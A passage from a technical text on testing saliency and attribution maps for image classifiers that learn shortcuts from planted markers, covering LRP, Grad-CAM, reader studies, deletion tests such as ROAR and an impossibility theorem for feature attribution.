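These results weaken the evidence that LRP detected the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the source tag in the PASCAL horse pictures. The classifier did rely on the tag, and LRP did highlight it, but Clark and colleagues argue that LRP might have highlighted such a conspicuous tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. Using the same LRP settings as the original study, they got similar highlights for networks that had never been trained on watermarked images.

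Editing the pictures confirmed the cheat. The original study also included a deep network that hardly used the tag, so it can serve roughly as an honest network. Its LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider instead. If LRP highlighted tags regardless of the classifier, we would expect the tag to be bright in those maps too.

This comparison gives LRP some support that the new experiments don't remove. That support is limited because the two classifiers had different architectures and LRP needs different rules for each, so the contrast could come from the rules. A second Fisher vector classifier, trained on the same pictures with the tags cut out, would have been a better control. If LRP's maps for that classifier had left the tag dark, the original interpretation would be much more secure.

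### Why Birchfield's honest network disagrees

Birchfield had such a control, and its maps never peaked on the white square. Clark and colleagues found that maps of networks trained without the marker highlighted it more than maps of any other networks. The two tests differed in many ways, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

In training, the square was on every automobile and no cat, while the watermark was only more common on dogs. This difference could explain why Birchfield's cheating network gave such clear maps, but it can't account for the honest network's zeros, because that network never saw the square in training.

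The score could explain these results, because a region can have above-average importance without containing the map's brightest pixel. A ratio of 2.4 over 12% of the image means that only 29% of the map's total lies on the watermark, so the brightest pixel could easily be on the dog's nose. Similarly, the white square could have received twice the average importance in Birchfield's honest network without ever containing the peak. The sample was also small. If it consisted of 25 images, finding no peaks on the square would be compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

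Birchfield used the input gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed the randomisation tests in 2018, while Clark and colleagues used neither. Birchfield's network also made it easy for a map to leave the corner dark. Only the highest response in each of its sixteen feature maps affects the score, so the input gradient can be nonzero in at most sixteen small patches. The corner would have been completely black unless the white square gave one of the filters its highest response.

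The square was opaque and in a corner, while the watermark was translucent and altered the fur that showed through it. A network that never learned to use the watermark may therefore still respond to the altered fur.

The easiest way to learn more is to rescore the existing maps, by counting how often the brightest pixel falls on the watermark in the maps of Clark and colleagues and calculating the mean ratio for Birchfield's square. Both published their code. If the watermark rarely contains the brightest pixel in networks trained without it, and the square has a high ratio in the network that doesn't cheat, then the scoring methods explain most of the conflict.

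If they don't, separating the remaining causes would require new networks. An exercise in Birchfield's chapter asks readers to shrink the square to 2×2 pixels, or dim it from white to light grey, and see whether Grad-CAM still reveals the cheating. A full experiment would also need networks that don't cheat, and would change one thing at a time. The experimenter would keep the architecture and the marker's size and position fixed, and make the marker either opaque or translucent. The marker would appear on all the training images of one class, on 80% of one and 20% of the other, on half of each, or on none. The experimenter would train perhaps twenty networks for each combination, give them all the same marked images, and compute maps with Birchfield's two methods, occlusion and the five methods that Clark and colleagues used.

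For networks that never saw the marker, a ratio near 2 with the translucent version and near 1 with the opaque one would suggest that translucency is the cause. If integrated gradients and LRP gave a ratio near 2 with both versions while Grad-CAM and the input gradient stayed near 1, the choice of method would be the cause. The score and the method seem the most likely explanations at present, since either could produce zeros in a network that doesn't use the marker, even if the marker always receives some extra importance.

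## Judging maps by eye

Someone checking an ordinary network usually has no mask to score the maps against and no honest network for comparison, so they judge a few maps by eye. Their judgement depends on the maps' numbers, how a program turned those numbers into colours, and what they expected to find.

### One map, several pictures

Suppose a cheating network classifies a marked cat as an automobile. A map for "cat" gives the white square −0.9, the ears +0.3 and everything else zero. If red marks evidence in favour and blue marks evidence against, the reader sees a dark blue square and pale red ears, which is correct. If the plotting program takes absolute values, the square is the brightest thing on the map, and the reader may conclude that the network treats white squares as a sign of a cat. If the program drops negative values, the reader sees only the ears and no sign of the cheat.

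Many methods don't offer this choice. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) examined eight methods in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, and only four produced negative values: integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps.

Rescaling can mislead even more. Suppose a map's values run from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The table shows how bright three of its pixels look under three common display methods, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

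| Value in the map | Rescaled to the map's own range | Divided by the map's maximum | Fixed scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0000015 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.000002 | 1 | 1 | 0.000002 |

In the second column, the map fills the whole range from black to white and looks exactly like a map whose original values were 0, 0.5 and 1. The reader can't see that the values are tiny, or that the black pixels have half the importance of the white ones. On the fixed scale, the whole map is black.

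Whether such a map means anything depends on what its numbers measure. If they are derivatives of a probability and brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning all 1,024 pixels of a black image white would change the probability by at most about 0.002, assuming the derivatives stayed constant. Such a small change could mean that the network barely responds to the image, but a network that is 99.9999% sure of its answer can produce the same map. If the program had used that network's score instead of its probability, the values would run from 1 to 2. The reader therefore needs to know the map's original range and which output the program used.

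Rescaling each map separately also hides the difference between a cheating network and an honest one. Suppose the cheating network's map gives the white square 0.8 and the rest of the image 0.01, while the honest network's map gives them 0.002 and 0.001. After rescaling, both maps show a white square on black. On a single scale, the honest network's map would be almost entirely dark.

Weak maps are hard to read on a fixed scale. Adebayo and colleagues described their maps for the bone-age networks as "quite faint". One way to brighten a map is to clip it before rescaling, for example by lowering every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile. Suppose one noisy pixel in a 32×32 map has the value 1, the marker's 25 pixels have 0.2 and the rest have 0.02. Rescaling alone leaves the marker dark grey, at 0.18, while clipping first turns it white. But if a four-pixel marker had the value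 1 and fifty pixels on the wheels had 0.2, clipping would make the marker and those wheel pixels equally white, hiding a fivefold difference in importance.

The colour scale can add structure too. A rainbow scale changes hue quickly at some values and slowly at others, so a gradual change in the numbers may look like a sharp border. Enlarging a coarse map can instead hide the steps between its cells. A 14×14 Grad-CAM map contains 196 numbers, but a 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels. Filling the gaps by smooth interpolation produces a rounded glow that seems to follow an object. Leaving the cells as visible squares looks cruder but shows how coarsely the method can locate anything.

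Many programs then lay the map over the photograph. In a grey image with equal parts of each, the displayed brightness is

$$\text{display} = 0.5 \times \text{photograph} + 0.5 \times \text{map}$$

When a greyscale map and the photograph are blended equally, a white square with no importance and a black tyre with the maximum importance both have a brightness of 0.5. Using colour for the map reduces this confusion, but the photograph's outlines still show through and can make a shapeless map look as if it traced the object. It is safer to put the photograph and the map side by side, as Birchfield did.

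### What readers bring to a map

Someone who knows about the white square will look at the corner first, and may count even a faint glow there as a discovery. Birchfield acknowledges that such tools can catch a shortcut "only if you know to check". Study instructions can also tell participants what to look for. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about a network that recognised wolves by the snow, and then had to mark any visual concepts that missed the object. The warning suited their task, which was to repair the networks, but such a study can't show whether they would have become suspicious without it.

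Readers also prefer tidy maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed input-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The maps came from three kinds of network: one trained normally, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to the image, and one trained like the second but with an extra step that smooths its feature maps. The students saw the maps in random order, without knowing which network had produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with one statement about whether the explanation was sufficient and another about whether they trusted the classification.

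| | Normal | Resistant | Resistant and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation is sufficient | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students put more trust in the networks that were about ten points less accurate on ordinary images. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, and one comment praised it because it "better matches the object". But when Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that the maps ranked highest, the maps from the smoothed networks did only slightly better than those from the normal ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.22 on clothing and 0.24 against 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The extra trust was partly justified, since the resistant networks were much harder to fool, but the students couldn't have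 known that from the maps. The study also included no cheating network, and it measured how plausible the maps were, not how faithful. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a network, so asking readers whether a map helped them isn't a reliable test either.

Even an honest researcher can make a weak method look good by choosing which examples to show. If a method highlights the marker clearly in only 10% of marked images, a researcher who looks through 50 maps has an 89% chance of finding at least three good ones, enough for a figure in a paper. Averaging over many images, as Hinns and Martens did with their tables of image parts, prevents this selection.

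Viewers' hardest habit to control is explaining whatever is bright. They conclude that the network recognises cars by their wheels if the map highlights the wheels, or that it uses context if the map highlights the road. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, in which the map supposedly explains something that isn't in the picture. They used vision-language models, which match images with text, so the user asks for a map by typing a word. For a picture of a horse and a dog, the word "sheep" also produced a bright map.

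Bilgiç and colleagues explain this with a little geometry. The model represents each word as a vector of length 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", and the map depends linearly on the vector, then

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + \text{remainder}$$

The cosine similarity between pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names averaged 0.59. At that value, if the remainder is small, the "sheep" map is nearly a copy of the "dog" map at 59% of its strength, and rescaling each map to its own range removes that difference in strength. A reader who trusted the "sheep" map would look for sheep-like features in the dog. For one combination of method and model, the maps overlapped with the object in the picture by 37.7% when the word named that object and by 36.7% when it named something absent.

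In the reader study, 200 participants had to say which class a map was about before learning the answer, so they couldn't fit a story to it. They then rated their confidence and, after seeing the correct class, their trust. A correction that removes the part of the vector shared with related words improved accuracy, confidence and trust. However, a map that neatly outlines a dog would do well in this study whether or not the network had used the dog.

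A meaningless map can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's answers. During training, some saw explanations, some saw none, and a third group saw maps of whatever stands out to the human eye, computed without using the classifier. The third group predicted the answers less well than the people who saw no explanation. This is worrying because Clark and colleagues found that maps from real attribution methods also depended largely on what stood out in the picture.

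### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested both the maps and the people reading them. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs, pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network then correctly classified 97% of pictures that contained only sky or bamboo, so the background was enough for it. Zhou and colleagues later showed, however, that a network trained on these images can recognise the animals too.

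They used SSIM to compare the maps from fifteen methods with two masks on 190 images. The plain mask is white on the background and black on the animal. The weighted mask is the plain mask multiplied by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
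| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The other nine methods scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on the plain mask and between 0.78 and 0.85 on the weighted one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a cheat that relies on the background.

The last two rows make that conclusion doubtful. SmoothGrad squared uses the squared values of a SmoothGrad map, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image. Squaring turns a pixel at 20% of the maximum into one at 4%, so these maps are probably dark apart from a few bright points. A dark map scores poorly against a mask that is mostly white. But the weighted mask is as dark as the method's own maps, so VarGrad can score 0.98 without highlighting much of the background. A method that always returned black maps would score a perfect 1. The weighted mask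 therefore tests whether the animal's presence changes the map, not whether the map reveals the cheat. The plain mask has the opposite weakness, since a white map would score roughly the share of the image that the background covers. The score of 0.62 is therefore hard to interpret without scores for a network that doesn't cheat.

The reader study used larger networks trained on ten dog breeds. In the cheating network's training images, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs, the network's answers and the maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for customers. The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

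| Maps | Honest network | Cheating network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Readers clearly preferred the honest network with two of the methods, but slightly preferred the cheating one with integrated gradients. Most said that the cheating network's maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty networks, such as one trained on random labels, much more firmly, usually because those networks had named the wrong breeds. The cheating network was probably the only faulty one whose answers looked fine, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training images.

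We can't tell how much the maps contributed, because every participant saw them. The photographs also had pasted backgrounds, so a participant might have become suspicious of a beagle in a canyon even without a map. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people can check dog breeds for themselves. People who couldn't judge the answers, as with many medical images, might rely more on the maps.

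### Readers who know about the cheat and readers who don't

In their 2022 reader study, Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw only the network's predictions. The study again used dog breeds and a scale from 1 to 5. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues randomly chose which participants to warn that the networks might be cheating. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested concept scores from TCAV and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each network.

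| What readers saw | Honest, not told | Cheating, not told | Honest, told | Cheating, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that readers who hadn't been told didn't conclusively reject the cheating network with any method, and that those who had been told rejected it only with concept scores. The table supports this conclusion if rejection means a median below the midpoint of 3, although a rating of 3 would give little warning to someone deciding whether to deploy a network.

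The maps do seem to have had some effect, though. Readers who hadn't been told gave the cheating network a median rating of 4 without maps and 3 with them, a statistically significant difference, while they gave the honest network 4 either way. The advantage of concept scores is also less clear if we compare the two networks. Among readers who had been told, the cheating network's median rating was one point lower than the honest network's with either concept scores or SmoothGrad. Concept scores may have made these readers more suspicious of both networks. Unlike maps, though, concept scores let someone who suspects a hospital tag check directly by asking for a score for "tag".

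Because participants were assigned at random, this design is good at showing what a warning changes, and the group without explanations shows what the maps add to the predictions. The design can't show whether readers failed because the maps lacked the information or because the readers didn't know how to use it, and a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. A low rating also doesn't prove that the reader found the marker, since any odd-looking map might lower the rating. Medians can hide disagreement as well. If 40% of readers chose 1, 20% chose 3 and 40% chose 5, the median would be 3, although 40% had firmly rejected the network.

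The two studies from 2026 measured whether readers found maps convincing or could guess their subject. Neither tested whether readers could tell networks that cheat from ones that don't.

### How to read maps blind

Judging maps fairly by eye requires the same controls as scoring them, plus some protection against the viewer's expectations. The following procedure combines safeguards that the published studies used separately.

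1. One person prepares packets of maps and another reads them. Each packet comes from one network, and nothing in it identifies the network.
2. The preparer draws the images at random and keeps all of them, including those with dull or confusing maps.
3. Some packets come from cheating networks and some from honest ones. Others contain constant maps or the output of an edge detector, at about the same average brightness as the real maps.
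4. All maps from one method share a single colour scale, which the preparer sets using networks that aren't in the test. The photograph appears beside the map, with the map's original range printed underneath.
5. A separate group of readers sees the same photographs and predictions without maps.
6. For each packet, readers write down whether the network cheats, which feature it relies on and how sure they are. They hand in all their answers before anyone reveals which packet is which.

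The preparer can then calculate the readers' hit rate and false-alarm rate, just as for a program. If readers report a cheat in 14 of 20 packets from cheating networks but also in 13 of 20 from the edge detector, they are probably reacting to outlines in the photograph. Constant maps should lead to no reports, so a reader who finds a cheat in one must be relying on the photograph or guessing.

Naming the feature matters because a reader can correctly say that a network cheats but be wrong about how. Someone who says it uses the grass, when it uses the hospital tag, shouldn't count as having found the cheat.

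Readers also learn as they go. A reader who sees a tag light up in the third packet will look for tags in the fourth and is no longer uninformed. The preparer can use a different marker for each cheating network, or give each reader only one packet with a given marker. If every photograph in a packet contains the same tag, the repetition alone reveals the marker, so packets should mix marked and unmarked images and include some harmless tags. To measure how much a warning helps, the preparer needs a second group of readers who know the marker from the start.

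### What looking is still good for

Looking at the maps is a quick way to find software faults. A person will notice at once if a map is shifted to one side, belongs to a different photograph or is blank, while a program may give it a good score.

Looking at the maps can also suggest a cheat that nobody thought to write a mask for, as it did with the horse pictures. A bright corner is weak evidence on its own, but the researcher can use it to decide which part of the images to edit. Even a method with many false alarms can be worth using, because a wrong lead takes only an afternoon of editing to check.

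## What the test shows about networks whose cheat is unknown

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a white square can check without a saliency map. They can paste the square into pictures of cats, run the network again and count how many cats it now calls automobiles. This takes two runs per picture and requires no baseline, colour scale or mask. Experimenters use the same check to confirm that a network cheats before they test any maps on it, so a method that passes has only found what they already knew. Passing matters only if the method also finds cheats that nobody suspected.

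### Finding a cheat without a map

Pasting works only if the user knows what the marker looks like. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculated the cost of a search when the user knows only where the marker might be. The search tries random values for the suspicious pixels and raises the alarm if the output ever changes by more than a set amount. For a single pixel, $n$ runs catch a network that is sensitive to it with probability

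$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that matters, $\delta$ is how far the search moves the pixel, and $L$ is the steepest slope the network's output can have. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% chance. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. At the same rate of growth, Birchfield's 25-pixel corner would take about twenty billion runs.

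This search guards against the worst case, a network that reacts only to one narrow combination of values. A less cautious user can divide the image into a 7×7 grid, cover one cell at a time and watch the output, which takes 49 runs. This method is occlusion, which produces a saliency map, so the objection counts less against maps in general than against more elaborate methods.

In 2023, Casper made the broader objection that an attribution method can reveal only which features of an individual input the network responds to, and that people could find these just as well by looking through test images and noting which features go with which answers. He knew of no study that compared the two approaches, and of only one case in which attribution had taught people something new about a network. In that case, highlighted words helped people write passages that fooled a language classifier, though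 this took them a lot of work.

The best reply is that people looking through images notice what they expect to matter. People overlooked the source tag in the PASCAL horse pictures until LRP highlighted that corner. A map can direct people to a place they would skip, even if they haven't thought of the feature first.

This counters the claim that maps add nothing, but it is an anecdote. Nobody counted the bright corners that turned out not to reveal a cheat, or gave a second group the same pictures and the same amount of time without maps. The closest study to such a comparison is the 2022 reader study by Adebayo and colleagues, but its ratings don't show whether anyone found the marker.

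### The leopard's dark edge

In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) describe a natural cheat that they first suspected from maps and then supported with an intervention. Their classifiers are simulated quantum circuits and lens systems, not ordinary neural networks. Each one transforms an encoded picture linearly and squares the result to get the class probabilities. Tongloy and Jomtarak can therefore take a class's probability, subtract the share it would have without any information, and split the rest exactly into contributions from the parts of the encoded picture. If the total light reaching the detector is held fixed, this split matches the one from integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

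Tongloy and Jomtarak trained a circuit to recognise ten kinds of object in 32×32-pixel photographs. In its maps, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge. The leopard photographs turned out to have a dark top row. Its mean brightness was 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the other classes. For the median leopard photograph, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border that covers 23% of the picture.

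They then filled the border of every picture with that picture's mean colour. Leopard accuracy fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. After they trimmed 4% from every side of the pictures and retrained the circuit, the border's median share of the leopard evidence was only 17%.

The intervention shows that the border mattered, but it affected more than the leopards. Only 30 of the 300 test pictures were leopards, so even a fall in leopard accuracy from 100% to 10% would explain nine of the 15 points lost. At least six points, or 18 pictures, must have come from other classes. Either those classes also had useful evidence near the edge, or the blank border disturbed the classifier. A sharper test would have been to add the dark row to pictures of other objects and count how many were then classified as leopards. The retrained circuit was also trained on randomly cropped pictures,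 which could have reduced its use of the edges even without the trim.

Casper's objection is partly justified here. Averaging each class's training pictures would have revealed the dark row at once, because its mean brightness was 54 for leopards and 168 for the other classes. But someone has to think of making an average picture, and it can't show whether the classifier uses the row. The case is good evidence that a map can lead people to a natural cheat, but weaker evidence for the usual methods on ordinary networks, which don't allow such an exact split.

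### When the marker isn't in the picture

Most tests that plant a cheat compute saliency maps of marked images. A hospital that buys a network trained at another hospital may have no X-rays with that hospital's tag, so it would have to discover the cheat from unmarked ones. The comparison of maps of unmarked images by Adebayo and colleagues gave little reason to think that maps would reveal the cheat.

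In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, for example, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom-right corner of training images that contained sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep.

Bacha and George say that methods that use only the test image can't reveal the square, because the square isn't in that image. That is slightly too strong, since an empty corner can be evidence. But a map that highlighted the empty corner would show the user only grass, which wouldn't suggest a red square.

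Their remedy is to compute the map on a training image instead. They first work out in which direction the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on the test image, and then do the same for each training image. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error, the similarity between the two directions is

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{test}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{train})\big)$$

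A high value means that training further on that training image would also help with the test image. Bacha and George take the most similar training images and compute the derivative of $S$ with respect to their pixels, which gives a saliency map for each. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

They checked separately that such maps pick out pixels that matter. They reduced training images to the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, then trained the network for one more step on each reduced image. The error on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead.

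In a larger experiment, Bacha and George trained 17 networks on pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles, each with a coloured patch on a different share of the training dogs, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the networks misclassified more ships that had the patch, and more of the saliency on training images fell inside the patch.

This trend is encouraging, but the experiment's test images were ships with the patch, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method works when the marker is missing. Part of the trend may also have a simpler cause. A training image can't have saliency on the patch if it has no patch, and such images become rarer as more dogs carry one. Networks trained with the patch on all three classes would have been a useful control. The method also needs the training images, which the buyer of a network often won't have.

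### Cheats with no place, and several cheats at once

Some cheats have no particular place in the image. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that cues linked to demographic groups can be diffuse and hard to assign to consistent regions. A faithful map of such a network may be faintly bright almost everywhere. Success with a hospital tag gives no reason to expect success here, because the difficulty lies in the format of the explanation, which would still be a number for each pixel even with a better attribution method.

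A natural dataset may also contain several cheats. Suppose that 20% of the images have a tag in the top-left corner and another 20% have a ruler along the bottom. In a map averaged over the whole dataset, each region gets only about a fifth of the importance it has in the images where it matters. The object is in every image, so its average importance could easily be higher than that of either cheat.

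Achara and colleagues therefore look for patterns that recur in parts of a dataset. They start with a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, that the network under examination might be using. They train a reference network for the same task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and another network to predict the attribute itself. For each image, they divide the three networks' maps into a grid and rank the cells by importance. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the ranks from the network under examination, the attribute network and the reference network. They remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear function of $w$ can predict, and correlate the remainders:

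$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\ r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high value suggests that the examined network and the attribute network share a spatial pattern that the reference network doesn't explain. The cells' contributions to the correlation form a map for that image, and a corresponding map shows the pattern shared with the reference network. Achara and colleagues then group images with similar pairs of maps.

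They applied this to five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and birds, and found groups with different spatial patterns and different error rates. The different error rates are more convincing than the different patterns, because the clustering program returns as many groups as the user requests, even for random maps. Covering the regions that their maps linked to the intended task made the networks considerably less accurate, but that supports the maps of the task more than the maps of the cheats. A cell can also count towards the shared pattern because it ranks lower than expected for both networks, so a bright cell may not be important to either network.

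The user has to name the attribute and have labels for it, so the method is designed for a partly known cheat. For example, someone may suspect that the network uses the patient's sex but not know which image features it relies on. Most tests that plant a cheat don't cover this case. They also rarely include two markers in the same dataset, so a method that showed only the strongest cheat would pass them.

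Planted markers also tend to be more conspicuous than natural cheats. Clark and colleagues found that several methods highlight conspicuous things in any network, which makes planted markers look easier to find than they are. That effect doesn't help reveal a natural cheat that doesn't stand out, such as slightly different contrast from one scanner. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) that networks can be trained to produce misleading maps, so a clean map may mean even less if the developer wants to hide a cheat.

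### What people mark, and what helps them

Researchers have other ways to validate maps, some of which work on ordinary networks without a planted marker, but each relies on an assumption that can fail.

Comparing maps with outlines drawn by people assumes that the network uses the same parts of the image as a person would, and a cheating network doesn't. Agreement can also arise without any learning. In one of the lens systems that Tongloy and Jomtarak trained, the positive evidence was 1.37 times as concentrated on the object as it would be if spread evenly. When they destroyed what the system had learned by shuffling all the trained values at random, the figure was still 1.18, so about half of the apparent agreement remained. They attribute this remainder to the encoding, which removes each picture's mean colour and so makes objects stand out.

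If maps help people in a study, the benefit might not come from information about the network. The maps might make readers more suspicious of every network, which helps if most of the networks in the study are bad. Even with proper controls, the result applies to the method, the display and the readers together, so it doesn't show which of them caused a failure.

### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

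A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the network does. It assumes that the network does worse because it has lost information it was using. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this assumption can fail badly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it had never seen such images. The experiments on AttributionLab's hand-set network pointed to the same problem.

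Comparing the result with random deletion helps. Tongloy and Jomtarak deleted the top 5% of pixels and accuracy fell from 73% to 9%, while deleting a random 5% left it at 71%. But they point out that the test is close to how their maps are defined, because deleting a pixel sets it to zero, the baseline from which the map measures that pixel's contribution. Occlusion has a similar advantage in any test that covers pixels.

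Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the pixels and retrain, a test known as ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method scores.

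They repeated this for several shares of deleted pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks each time. The input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or a random ranking, and often did worse than the random ranking. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't help, although people often prefer its tidier maps. SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad did far better than a random ranking.

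ROAR assumes that the old network used whatever information the new one can't learn. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks are different and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. This is a serious weakness when the network cheats. Suppose a map of each marked automobile correctly ranks the 25 pixels of Birchfield's white square highest. ROAR turns the white square grey. If the maps of cats highlight other places, the grey square in the corner still identifies an automobile, so the new network learns to use it, accuracy stays high, and the correct map scores badly.

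If the maps of cats also highlight the empty corner, the marker disappears. But the new network can then learn to recognise the animals and automobiles, as Birchfield's original network did, so the maps still score poorly. Tongloy and Jomtarak ran into a version of the grey-square problem with their own maps. They found that the pattern of deleted pixels was enough to reveal the class, and concluded that ROAR couldn't rank maps of that kind.

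In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another fault in ROAR, which is that it rewards blurry maps. They retrained on photographs of 200 bird species after deleting either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle, neither of which depends on the network.

| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
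| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A new network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing head. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it makes the deleted area more compact, and it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. Compact deletions may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects.

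Song and colleagues also prove that a map can improve its score by losing all its information about the network. In a version of their example, each image has two pixels, and only the left one determines the label, but a badly trained network uses the right one. A correct map highlights the right pixel. ROAR deletes that pixel and trains a new network, which learns the label perfectly from the left one, so the map fails. A fixed map that highlights the left pixel for every network gets the best possible score. Someone looking for a cheat needs to know which pixels a particular network uses, but ROAR measures which pixels are useful for predicting the label.

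### Axioms and an impossibility theorem

One can also derive an attribution method from properties that any good explanation should have. This assumes that a method with those properties will answer the user's question. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two popular properties may not be enough.

One property is completeness, which requires the numbers in a map to add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. The other is linearity, which requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the number it would get if its function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

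The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when a pixel changes within some distance of its present value, and who sees only the attribution. It has two further conditions. The pixel must be able to vary continuously, with at least part of the baseline outside the range that the user is asking about. And the possible networks must include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Any rule for deciding between two behaviours then satisfies

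$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

For a user looking for cheats, the rule's sensitivity is the probability that it flags the cheating network it misses most often, and its specificity is the probability that it clears the honest network it wrongly flags most often. A user who ignored the map and tossed a coin would do as well as one who followed the rule.

An example with one pixel shows why. The pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and the user asks whether a change of up to 0.1 matters. By completeness, the attribution must equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Each network's output is linear between the values in the table.

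| Network | Output at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Does a small change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Networks A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to a small change. The attribution for D is zero although D responds as strongly as B. The plain gradient is correct for all four, since it is 0 for A and C and 5 for B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for this question if the change is small enough, but it can fail for larger changes.

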